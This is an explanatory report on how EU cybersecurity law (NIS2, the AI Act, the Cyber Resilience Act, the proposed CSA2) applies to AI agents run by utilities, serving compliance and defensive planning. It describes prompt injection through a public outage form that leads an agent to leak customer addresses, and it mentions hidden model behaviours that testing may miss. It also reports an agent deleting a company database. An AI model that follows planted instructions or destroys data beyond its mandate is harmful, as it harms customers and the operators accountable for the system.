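Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which Nannini and colleagues describe as models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) or designated by the Commission. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and adequately protect the models and the infrastructure they run on.

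These duties help protect a distributor but give it little information. If the developer secures its servers properly, an attacker is less likely to tamper with the model behind the agent. However, the incident reports go to authorities, and Article 55 does not entitle customers to the test results. Some developers publish a "system card" that summarises their tests. The distributor should read it, bearing in mind that the developer tested the model without the distributor's connectors or permissions.

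### What the contract should secure

The distributor has to get most of what it needs by contract. The Commission's annex to NIS2 does not bind the distributor, but it is a useful template. It calls for contracts that cover, where appropriate, security requirements, incident notification, audits, vulnerability handling, subcontractors and what happens when the contract ends. Each of these terms needs some adjustment for an agent.

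The contract should name the exact version of the model and forbid the vendor to replace it without notice. Thirty days' notice would give the distributor time to run its old alerts through both versions, provided the old one remains available. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the vendor may need to switch immediately, and should then notify the distributor the same day. The same clause should cover new connectors and changes to the system prompt, because either can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model.

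The contract should have a separate clause on logs because each party holds only part of the record. The distributor's server log shows that the agent's account restarted the server at 3:04, but only the vendor's systems show what the agent had read, which version of the model replied and which tool it called. The clause should let the distributor export the vendor's records at any time and require the vendor to keep them for at least several months, since an investigation may begin long after the event.

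Timing is the main difficulty with incident notices. NIS2 requires an entity to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating, where applicable, whether the entity suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. Suppose the developer promises to notify the vendor of a breach within 48 hours, and the vendor promises the distributor the same. The distributor could learn of the breach four days after the developer did. Its own 24 hours would start only then, but an attacker might have had access to its servers for all four days.

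A better clause would require the vendor to call a staffed number within, say, eight hours of suspecting an incident that could affect the distributor's agent. The call need only cover what the early warning requires, and the vendor can send technical details later. The clause should also require the vendor to demand similar notice from its own suppliers. A clause that counts the hours only from when the vendor has "confirmed" an incident is much weaker, because confirmation can take a week.

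Few developers of large models will let a regional utility inspect their offices, but the Commission's annex accepts a right to receive audit reports instead of a right to audit. The distributor should check what such a report covers, since the auditor may have examined the vendor's office network and passwords without testing the agent. For a hosted agent, permission to run prompt injection tests on a copy is probably more useful than inspecting the vendor's offices.

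The exit clause should let the distributor take its logs, settings, instructions and the agent's stored memory, in a form that another vendor's software can read. The vendor should then delete its copies, and the distributor should revoke every account and key. The distributor can't take the model, and no contract can stop a government from ordering a developer to cut off foreign customers, as happened with two of Anthropic's models in June. The clause helps with a planned move, but the distributor has to rely on its continuity plan if it suddenly loses access to the model.

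A 400-person distributor may not have the bargaining power to get all this. Large developers sell on standard terms, and a vendor cannot promise notice of model changes if its own supplier refuses to give it. Article 21 still requires measures that suit the risk. If the vendor won't give notice, the distributor can limit the agent to reading logs and suggesting restarts, and have an engineer carry them out.

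### The G7's list of AI components

The distributor has to know what components an agent contains before it can ask about them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote the document with the European Commission, and Germany's BSI and its Italian counterpart led the work.

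The elements supplement those in an ordinary SBOM and fall into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance measures. For the distributor's agent, a complete list would name each model, its developer and version, and any earlier model it derives from. It would show which outside services the agent calls, how data flows to them, and whether anyone uses that data to improve a model. It would also name the libraries and tools the agent depends on and describe the agent's protections against prompt injection.

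Keeping a list of each agent's components could save days when something goes wrong. If researchers discover malicious code in a popular connector, a distributor with these lists can search them in minutes. Without them, it has to write to every vendor and wait. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) includes faster responses to vulnerabilities and breaches among the benefits, and notes that the document is expected to change as the technology does.

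The lists would be weakest on the model, the part the distributor most needs to track. Under the G7 document, a list should include a hash of the model, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone alters them. But a vendor that reaches the model over the internet does not have the files, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says whoever compiles the list should then mark the hash "unknown". They should do the same for the version if the developer does not provide one. For many hosted agents, the list might therefore show the model's name but little to prove it is the same model as last month. Still, if the version is marked "unknown", the distributor knows to ask for a dated version in the contract.

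The group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which it thought could help assess the impact of a compromise, especially for agents. It decided against this for now, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. An agent that only drafts tickets and one that can reboot 200 servers could therefore have nearly identical lists. The distributor has to add the agent's permissions from its own register of access rights.

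The document is voluntary, and the group states that a component list does not provide enough security unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the document could help with some duties under the AI Act. The document may matter more under NIS2 as evidence of the state of the art, because vendors can now less easily claim that nobody knows what an AI component list should contain. The CRA separately requires manufacturers to take care over the components they build into their products.

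### Coordinated assessments and the January 2026 proposals

A single utility can't judge whether a foreign government might use a supplier against it. Article 22 of NIS2 therefore lets the Cooperation Group, in which member states work together on cybersecurity, assess the supply chains of specific critical IT services, systems or products that the Commission selects. The group carries out these assessments with the Commission and ENISA, and they can cover non-technical risks, such as a supplier's ties to a state. Article 21(3) requires entities to take the results into account. Article 22's wording would allow an assessment of hosted language models, and the distributor would then have to consider the findings when choosing an agent.

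The duty to consider findings is mild, but in January 2026 the Commission proposed much stronger powers in a new Cybersecurity Act, usually called CSA2. The European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, says CSA2 would set up a framework for securing IT supply chains in 18 critical sectors. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission or at least three member states could request a coordinated assessment. The EU would identify "key ICT assets" and could then restrict high-risk suppliers of those assets.

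According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), the original text would have let the Commission designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Those suppliers would have lost access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement, and entities in critical sectors might have had to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* lists grounds for concern about a country, including laws that make companies report vulnerabilities early to its authorities, a lack of effective judicial or democratic oversight, and credible signs of malicious cyber activity from its territory.

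Member states supported the bill's general aims but disliked its supplier mechanism. In May, the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) recorded requests for clarity on how the EU would identify key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the bill had the right legal basis. The supplier mechanism was still the most controversial point when ministers debated the bill in June, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) called the framework a positive step but warned that it could lead to far-reaching measures. By July, many governments wanted more national control over decisions on suppliers, according to a document seen by the news service MLex (Tar, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules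 to give them more control*, 2026).

At the end of November, governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that the EU would instead look at individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before the bill can become law.

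The debate has mostly concerned Huawei and telecoms equipment, but the framework could also reach AI suppliers. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes key assets as components, systems or services whose failure or manipulation could significantly affect a critical sector. An agent that can restart control-room servers and the hosted model behind it might well qualify, but an agent that summarises meetings almost certainly would not. If the EU lists companies instead of countries, it would have to decide about each model developer separately.

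A model that the distributor downloads and runs on its own servers would be a harder case. The developer couldn't switch it off or read the distributor's logs, so two common worries about foreign suppliers would largely disappear. But the developer might have trained the model to behave differently in certain situations, and testing would be unlikely to reveal this. Inside Privacy's examples of grounds for concern also don't include a friendly government cutting off access to a model, which is what disrupted customers in June.

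The companion proposal to amend NIS2 makes smaller changes but might affect the distributor's daily work more. The European Commission found that the supply-chain duty had led entities to send suppliers long questionnaires in different formats. A vendor with 60 utilities as customers may have to answer the same question about passwords in 60 ways. The Commission plans guidelines recommending how much information to request and in what format, partly to stop entities from passing NIS2 duties on to suppliers that the directive does not cover. Shorter questionnaires would help small vendors, but a standard one that left out model versions and connectors would make it harder for a distributor to insist on that information.

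The proposal would also let entities use a European certificate to prove compliance with some or all of their risk-management duties, and supervisors could not then order further security audits on the points it covers. ENISA would analyse risks across borders and could consider how far entities depend on the same suppliers. This analysis seems especially useful for agents, because ten distributors might each choose a different vendor and believe they had spread their risk, while all ten vendors used the same model. None of the distributors could see this from its own contract. Member states would have 12 months to write the amendments into national law after they entered into force, so even if the proposal were agreed quickly, the distributor would have to rely on its own questions and contracts for at least another year.

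## When an agent counts as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires companies to secure their software before they sell it, which could spare the distributor some of these questions. It applies only to a "product with digital elements", which must connect to a device or network, as any agent does, and be supplied in the course of business. With most agents, the hard part is telling whether the vendor supplies a product or only a service.

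The Commission approved guidance on this on 27 July 2026. Formal adoption has to wait for the translations, but the wording should be final, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce the CRA will probably follow it.

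### Where the software runs

According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance treats software as a product if the user obtains it and runs it on their own systems, but not if it runs elsewhere and the user only accesses it. Phone apps and browser extensions are therefore products, while a web application that people use only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product.

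An agent that the distributor installs on its own servers is clearly a product under the CRA, and the vendor that sells it under its own name is the manufacturer. The CRA has no minimum company size, so it also covers a vendor with 30 staff.

An agent that people use only through a website falls outside the CRA. Suppose a hospital clerk opens an agent in a browser tab and gives it a password for the appointment system. The agent could then cancel thousands of appointments, but none of the vendor's code runs on the hospital's machines, so there is no product. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) referred to making software available "for download or remote access", which might have covered the clerk's agent, but the final text makes that reading hard to defend.

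Legislators left hosted services to NIS2, but a 30-person vendor is normally too small for that law. If its agent runs only on the web, neither NIS2 nor the CRA would require the vendor to test it, fix flaws or report an attack.

### The model behind an installed agent

Many installed agents rely on a remote language model for most of their reasoning. A client program on the distributor's server collects the logs and carries out the restart, while the model determines which action to take. The CRA treats remote processing as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. A hosted model clearly meets the first condition, so whether it is part of the product depends on who developed it.

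If the vendor trained the model itself, the model is part of the product and the vendor has to secure both. If the vendor rents access to another company's model, the European Commission's draft guidance suggests that the model is not part of the product. In it, the Commission wrote that "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" refers to tailor-made software, built solely for the manufacturer and owned by it. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) had argued for a similar limit, which would exclude general-purpose cloud services not developed for a particular product. Either wording excludes a model that any customer can rent.

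The vendor still has to deal with the model's risks. Under the draft, a manufacturer treats a rented online application much like a component from another company. It must assess the risks, check the supplier and put controls on its own product. A vendor that cannot change the model would therefore have to limit what the client program can do in response to the model's output, as Nannini and colleagues also recommend.

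The draft is less clear about a vendor that adapts a licensed model, for example by training it further on maintenance records. It excludes "slightly modified versions" of a supplier's service from the product, but a little extra training can noticeably change how a model reacts to planted instructions.

It is also unclear whether an open model is part of the product when a vendor downloads it and runs it on a rented platform. It probably would be, because the draft treats applications that a manufacturer deploys on such a platform as the manufacturer's own, even if it acquired them. The same model would be outside the product if the vendor accessed it through the model developer's interface. This is odd because the draft also states that who operates the remote processing is not decisive.

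### A connector on the customer's server

The distributor that rents a hosted agent may have a product without realising it. If the agent's vendor supplies a connector that runs on the distributor's server, that connector is a product, however small. The hosted agent then seems to meet all three conditions for remote processing, because the connector cannot restart anything without the agent's instructions and the vendor developed both. The draft lists sending commands to a device as an example of a function that may depend on such processing.

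The vendor might object that it sells a service and that the connector is incidental. The draft partly addresses this objection with the example of a banking app. The CRA's requirements cover the parts of the bank's systems that process data for the app, but not the bank's whole network. By analogy, the CRA would require the agent's vendor to secure the software that reads the logs and orders the restarts, but not its payroll system.

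This argument fails if the distributor's engineers wrote the connector or downloaded it from an unrelated project, because the connector's maker then did not develop the agent. The distributor should therefore ask the vendor in writing whether it regards the hosted agent as part of a product. If the vendor says no, that also means it does not intend to follow the CRA.

### Agents that an entity builds or changes

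A distributor that builds an agent for its own use does not put it on the market, so the CRA does not apply to the agent. A recital in the CRA confirms this for software that public bodies develop or modify exclusively for themselves. For companies, it follows from the general rule that the CRA covers only products supplied commercially.

Some of the agent's parts may still be products. A monitoring program that the distributor bought has a manufacturer with duties under the CRA. A free open-source connector usually does not, although an organisation that supports the project over the long term may have lighter duties as a "steward". A downloaded language model is harder to classify because the CRA defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are numbers that other code uses. The definition does not clearly include the model, although it would be strange if the agent's most important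 part were not software.

An organisation that supplies its agent to others can be a manufacturer under the CRA. For example, an IT subsidiary that develops an agent and sells it to six utilities is a manufacturer. A contractor that builds a custom agent and delivers it under its own name probably is too, since the CRA makes only limited concessions for tailor-made products. An essential entity can also become a manufacturer by offering software to its customers, as in the draft's example of a bank that places its own banking app on the market. An electricity company that offers a free phone app with an agent for reporting outages would be in a similar position, because supply can be commercial even when the product is free.

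A change to a purchased agent is a "substantial modification" under the CRA if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the final guidance, states that whoever carries out such a modification becomes the manufacturer. Under Article 22 of the CRA, however, a customer becomes the manufacturer only if it also makes the modified product available on the market. A distributor that connects a purchased agent to its control room for its own use therefore does not become a manufacturer, although it might become a provider under the AI Act. If it sells the modified agent to a neighbouring utility, it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole agent if the change affects the whole agent's security.

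The CRA also excludes some products that have their own safety rules. Steptoe's *CRA Countdown* gives medical devices as an example, and the law leaves out motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment too. The exclusion depends on how the law classifies the product, not on who buys it. If a hospital uses one agent, sold as a medical device, to adjust patients' doses and another to restart its servers, the CRA covers only the second. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which certain products follow the assessment procedure of the European Health Data Space, the EU's law on health data, instead of the CRA's.

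### What the manufacturer has to do

From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer of an agent must assess its cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. Under NIS2, the distributor may take cost into account, and its board may accept some remaining risk. But according to Orrick, a manufacturer cannot base its assessment on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures do not adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

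This could have a large effect on agents, because no filter reliably stops prompt injection. A vendor could not just record the risk and sell the agent. It might have to leave out the function that deletes files, make the client program ask for confirmation, or sell the agent only for diagnosis.

The CRA's first annex lists the security requirements. Several of them have fairly obvious consequences for an agent:

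- **Secure defaults:** the agent could arrive with permission to read logs only, and the customer would have to switch on restarts.
- **Access control:** the client program has to reject commands from anyone without the right to give them.
- **A small attack surface:** a connector to email should not be active in an agent that only maintains servers.
- **Logging:** the agent has to record relevant internal activity, which for an agent should include the tools it called.
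- **Security updates:** these install automatically by default where that is appropriate, but the customer can postpone them or opt out.

The distributor will probably want to opt out of automatic updates, at least for the agent itself, so that it can test each new version first.

Manufacturers must also take care over the components they use, including free ones. A vendor that builds an open-source library into its agent is responsible for the agent as a whole, but not for the library's own compliance. For rented cloud services, the draft lets a manufacturer support its checks with evidence such as an ISO 27001 certificate or proof that the supplier meets the Commission's detailed NIS2 rules. A vendor should not rely on these documents alone for a language model, because they describe how the developer protects its servers but contain little about how the model responds to a malicious instruction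 planted in its input.

The manufacturer must produce a software bill of materials in a machine-readable format, covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. It does not have to share this list with customers, but market surveillance authorities can ask for it. A hosted model from another company might not appear on the list, because it is not part of the product. Under the draft, the manufacturer would at least have to describe its reliance on that service in the technical documentation.

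During the product's support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and test the product regularly. Orrick points out that manufacturers must also review whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same ones is not enough. If a vendor tested its agent against the same 50 planted instructions every quarter, its tests would soon be out of date.

The support period is at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. cyberresilienceact.eu notes that products with a longer expected life should have longer support. If a developer withdraws an agent's underlying model after 18 months, the vendor has to replace the model and continue to handle vulnerabilities until the support period ends. The vendor must also tell buyers the month and year in which support ends.

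When the model behind an agent changes, the vendor may need a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the CRA. Under the draft, a major change that the developer makes to a rented model is not a substantial modification of the agent, because the model is not the vendor's responsibility. The Commission only encourages manufacturers to make sure that their cloud suppliers keep them informed. If the vendor itself switches to a different model, the ordinary test applies, and the switch is a substantial modification if it alters the agent's purpose or brings risks that the original assessment did not foresee. A vendor that plans to replace its model every few months can account for this in its first assessment, but it then has to explain how it will control a model that does not yet exist.

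### Important products and missing standards

Manufacturers of most products carry out the conformity assessment themselves and then apply the CE mark, so the mark on an ordinary agent will not mean that an outsider has tested it. The rules are stricter for the "important" products listed in Annex III of the CRA, which fall into two classes. In the first class, a manufacturer can assess its own product only if it applies a suitable harmonised standard, common specification or certification scheme. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. Products in the second class, such as firewalls, generally need outside assessment or certification.

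The list has no entry for AI agents, but an agent could fall under several other entries. One that collects and analyses security alerts might be a security information and event management system. One that grants and withdraws administrator rights might fall under identity management, which the European Union's detailed description says includes privileged access management tools. The distributor's agent comes closest to a network management system, though restarting a crashed program is not clearly network management. The list covers general-purpose virtual assistants only if they are for smart homes.

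A product's classification depends on its core functionality, which extra features do not change. The recital on this point, reprinted by the Norwegian site Europalov, gives the example of an operating system that includes a calculator. Likewise, a security monitoring system that contains an agent is still a security monitoring system, and an agent that reads suppliers' bulletins through a built-in browser is not a browser. If the vendor sells the agent as a separate add-on, however, the add-on is a product in its own right, so its own core functionality has to be assessed.

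Browsers are the only category whose official description mentions agents. It includes "browsers with AI agent integration". Browsers are in the first class of important products, so their manufacturers would like a standard that lets them assess themselves. At a March 2026 meeting of the web standards body W3C (2026), a participant asked whether the definition covered "agentic things". ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), a draft that the European telecoms standards institute sent out for public comment and a vote in August, quotes the official description but excludes browsers with AI agents from its scope.

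A company that builds an agent into its browser would thus be making an important product but could not rely fully on the standard for browsers. The final guidance might offer a way around this. According to Orrick, a manufacturer can assess its own product if it applies a standard to the core functionality and takes further measures for the rest. A browser maker could try to treat the agent as part of the rest, but that argument is weak because ETSI excluded the whole browser, not only its agent. Unless the final version of the standard changes this, a cautious manufacturer would use an outside assessor, who would not have an agreed standard for the agent either.

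ETSI's *prEN 304 635 V1.0.1*, a draft for software that runs virtual machines and containers, excludes "any usage of AI agents" from its scope. This wording seems easier to work with, because a manufacturer could apply the standard to the product and deal with the agent separately. The two exclusions are understandable, since methods for testing agents are immature, but they leave the standards with the least guidance on the feature that adds the most unfamiliar risk.

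Under the Commission's July schedule, the standards for particular product types are due by the end of 2026. Even if they arrive on time, companies will have slightly less than a year to apply them before the CRA's main deadline.

### Reporting flaws that attackers use

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the CRA has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. An attacker who tampers with the vendor's update server would cause a severe incident even if the agent itself had no flaw.

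| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month after the full notification |

If the vendor becomes aware at noon on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its agent, the early warning is due by noon on Tuesday and the notification by noon on Thursday. If it releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks after that. A manufacturer generally becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty, so a call from a worried customer does not necessarily trigger these deadlines, but the vendor cannot delay investigating it.

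The manufacturer reports once, through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA set up. According to the European Union's page on reporting, the notification goes to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally reaches ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but can delay this in exceptional cases, for example because wider knowledge of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* adds that anyone may use the platform for voluntary reports, so the distributor could report a flaw in its agent even if the vendor refused.

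The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities also covers products sold before the duty began. A vendor that sold an agent in 2024 and has since abandoned it must still report them. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after the support period, when the manufacturer no longer has to fix vulnerabilities. Manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it.

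### Whether a prompt injection is reportable

If an attacker types an instruction into the distributor's outage form and the agent follows it, sending customers' addresses to a stranger, the attacker seems to have exploited a vulnerability in the agent. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that follows strangers' instructions is susceptible, the attacker is malicious, and the distributor gave no permission.

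Every agent built on a language model has some tendency to follow instructions planted in the text it reads. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If this general tendency counted as one, selling almost any agent would be illegal, which legislators can hardly have intended. If all prompt injection were a single vulnerability, vendors could also argue that they never have to report it, because they knew attackers were using it well before reporting duties started in September 2026.

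It makes more sense to treat each route as a separate vulnerability. In the distributor's case, the flaw might be that the client program sends data to any address the model outputs, which the vendor can fix by restricting the addresses. If an attacker uses that route, the vendor should report it, and the final report is due after the fix. When an attacker gets an agent to write a misleading ticket using only functions the agent needs for its work, it is much less clear that the product has a correctable flaw. Even then, a cautious vendor might send the early warning, since a short notice is much less trouble than a dispute about whether it was due.

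Under the final guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw that comes from another company's component, such as an agent's language model, if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must also tell whoever maintains the component, unless they already know. If attackers have used the flaw only against another vendor's agent, reporting is voluntary. A researcher who demonstrates an injection in good faith does not trigger the duty to report, because no malicious actor is involved.

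Some injections will be reportable under the second trigger regardless. If the planted text makes the agent download malware onto the outage server, for example, the attack has put malicious code into a user's systems. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, with no attacker involved, the incident does not meet the first trigger and would be hard to fit under the second.

### What the buyer gains

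The distributor benefits from the vendor's duties under the CRA without having to negotiate for them. After an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, the vendor must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Security updates are generally free. The vendor must also supply instructions for secure use, which the distributor can compare with the agent's actual settings. All of this helps the distributor assess its supplier under NIS2.

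These benefits may arrive after the December 2027 deadline. Software counts as placed on the market when its manufacturer first offers that version, and later downloads of the same version do not change that date. A vendor could release an agent in November 2027 and still sell it in 2029 without meeting the design requirements, as long as it made no substantial modification. Even if it made one, according to Orrick, it would not have to make the entire older product comply. A distributor buying an agent in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first released it and whether it carries the CE mark for the CRA.

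The distributor can also demand more than the law requires, such as the component list or the results of prompt injection tests. A recital in the CRA confirms that any organisation may set stricter requirements for products it buys, and that member states may do so for products that essential entities use. Public buyers have further duties when they procure such products.

If a hosted agent falls outside the CRA, the distributor has to obtain even the basic terms by contract. It might prefer a version it can install, because the vendor must then by law fix flaws and report attacks. But the distributor would have to maintain it on its own servers, and a company with two IT staff may do that less well than a competent vendor.

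## Which agent failures must be reported under NIS2

The electricity distributor has its own duty to report serious failures under NIS2, no matter who maintains the agent. The duty applies when an event is an "incident" and is "significant". The first test is harder for agents, because an agent can wipe a database while every system around it works as configured.

### What counts as an incident

Article 6 of NIS2 defines an incident as an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services accessed through network and information systems. The directive doesn't define "compromising" or any of these four properties. In ordinary security usage, data is available if the people entitled to it can access it, and authentic if it comes from its stated source. It has integrity if nobody has wrongly changed it, and it is confidential if only the right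 people can read it.

Lawyers can read "compromising" in two ways. On the broad reading, any event that damages the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or a service is an incident, whatever caused it. On the narrow reading, an event is an incident only if something, such as a stolen password or a failed disk, defeats the system's protection. An account that acts only within its permissions would then not cause an incident, even if it damaged data.

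The text favours the broad reading. Under a recital in NIS2, the all-hazards measures against "incidents" also cover system failures and human error, which would make little sense if these could not cause an incident. The entity must also state in its early warning, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act, which would be pointless if every incident had an attacker.

The clearest evidence that a misconfiguration can compromise data is a rule for domain name companies in the European Commission's implementing regulation. The rule treats an incident that compromises data as significant, except when the data of a small number of domain names is incorrect "because of misconfiguration". The exception would be unnecessary if a misconfiguration could not compromise data.

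Entities have to report only significant incidents, so the directive's second test already excludes trivial cases from reporting. This weakens the practical argument for the narrow reading, which is that employees overwrite the wrong file every day and the word "incident" isn't much use if it covers all these mistakes.

### Four ways an agent can fail

Prompt injection is usually the easiest failure to classify as an incident. Suppose someone types an instruction into the distributor's outage form, and the agent sends a list of customers' addresses to a stranger. This is an incident because the definition concerns what happened to the data, and the addresses are no longer confidential. It doesn't matter that the attacker used a public form and the agent used its own account.

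An incident is harder to classify if the agent follows the planted instruction but a firewall blocks it from sending anything. The customers' data is safe, so this looks like a near miss. But a stranger briefly controlled a program with administrator rights, which arguably compromised the integrity of the service. That argument is stronger if the instruction stays in the agent's stored memory. The case then resembles one that the Commission treats as significant, in which an attacker positions itself in a network to disrupt it later.

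An agent can also destroy data without any attacker. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. If the distributor's agent did this to its outage records, there would be no compromise under the narrow reading, because the agent had permission to delete and the database carried out a valid command. Under the broad reading, there would be an incident, because records that the distributor needed are gone. The all-hazards principle supports the broad reading.

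The broad reading still needs a limit, because an agent that deletes old records when their retention period ends compromises nothing. The sensible test is whether the distributor's own policies called for the deletion. Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, similarly distinguishes technical access from permission. Its *Linee Guida NIS* (2025) describes an "abuse of granted privileges", in which a user has working credentials for some data but accesses it illicitly, for example in breach of the organisation's policies. The Italian rule covers access by users, so it applies to an agent's deletions only by analogy.

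Wrong advice is the agent failure least likely to be reportable under NIS2. For example, a hospital's agent might leave a penicillin allergy out of its summary of a patient's record, and a doctor who relies on the summary might then prescribe penicillin. The better view is that this is not an incident, because nobody altered the record, which still contains the allergy, and the summary was wrong from the start. NIS2 protects "processed" data as well as stored data, so a lawyer could argue that the summary is processed data without integrity, but if wrong output were enough, every bad forecast from a spreadsheet would be an incident. The hospital may still have to report the error as a medical accident under other rules.

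The answer changes if the agent's summary overwrites the allergy in the patient's record, because the stored data is then wrong. It also changes if an attacker planted the error in material the agent read. A person who follows bad advice may also cause an incident directly. For example, if the distributor's engineer shuts down a healthy server because the agent suggested it, the service is unavailable through human error.

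A model outage stops the agent without touching the distributor's data. It literally fits the definition of an incident, because a service the distributor reaches over a network becomes unavailable. The all-hazards recital also lists telecommunication and power failures. However, Article 23 requires a report only if an incident significantly affects the entity's own services. Customers would not notice a stopped agent on a quiet night, but they will notice if the outage server fails that same night and nobody restarts it until seven in the morning. The distributor cannot then leave the report to its vendor, because the duty applies even when an entity outsources the maintenance of its systems.

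A government order that cuts off a model, like the American one in June 2026, does not clearly count as "compromising" a service, because the developer switches it off deliberately and lawfully. Under the Commission's regulation, scheduled interruptions are not significant incidents for the companies it covers. This exception would not apply to a cloud company whose customers lost their model overnight, because the interruption was not scheduled.

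### When an incident is significant

Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss" for the entity, or considerable damage, including non-material damage, to other people or organisations. Regulators have set their thresholds for financial loss far above €200, although the text could be read literally as applying "severe" only to operational disruption, which would make a loss of that size enough.

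The directive itself sets no numerical thresholds for reporting. A recital suggests considering how far the service still works, how long the incident lasts and how many people it affects. The entity's first assessment should also consider how important the affected systems are and what happened in past similar incidents.

The word "capable" widens the duty considerably. Suppose the agent deletes the outage database at 3:00 on a calm night, and an engineer restores it by 3:40, before any customer notices. The deletion happened, so this is an incident and not a near miss, and the distributor has to consider what it could have led to. It is more reasonable to ask what this incident could have become if nobody had intervened than what it would have done in worse conditions. A supervisor might argue that the same 40 minutes would have been severe during a storm, but that seems to go too far,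 because almost any incident would be significant on a bad enough night.

Even on that reading, the agent's permissions matter, because the incident could have become much worse if its account could also delete the billing records and backups than if it could reach only one database. A distributor with an accurate register of access rights can show its supervisor why a small incident could not have grown. Least privilege may therefore reduce the number of incidents the distributor must report, as well as the damage they cause.

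### Thresholds in numbers

The Commission's implementing regulation sets numerical thresholds for the digital companies it covers, such as cloud and managed service providers. They do not bind the distributor, but they may bind the company that hosts its agent. For cloud and managed service providers, an incident is significant if it meets any one of several criteria, including these:

| What happened, or in the first two rows could have happened | Threshold |
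|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | More than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower |
| Death or considerable damage to someone's health | Any case |
| Service completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes |
| Service slow or partly unavailable | More than an hour, for more than 5% of users in the EU or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Data compromised by a suspected malicious act | Any amount |
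| Data compromised by any cause | Impact on more than 5% of users in the EU or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller |

In the last two rows, the damage is the same, but whether the vendor must report it can depend on the cause. The vendor has to report it if an attacker gets a hosted agent to delete one small customer's data, but may not have to if the agent deletes the data by mistake.

The threshold for financial loss is €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a managed service provider with 80 staff and a turnover of €8 million, it is €400,000. Suppose its agent mistakenly deletes the data of one of the provider's 40 customers. The provider pays €270,000 in compensation, €80,000 for investigators and lawyers, and €30,000 in overtime. It also spends €40,000 on better monitoring, but the regulation excludes fines and the cost of improvements made after an incident.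 The loss is therefore €380,000, which is below the threshold.

Three months later the same flaw causes another deletion, which costs €25,000. The regulation treats incidents as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together cost more than the threshold. The two deletions cost €405,000 together, so they qualify. This rule suits agents well because the same model can repeat the same mistake at one customer after another. The regulation requires the companies it covers to check for such patterns every quarter.

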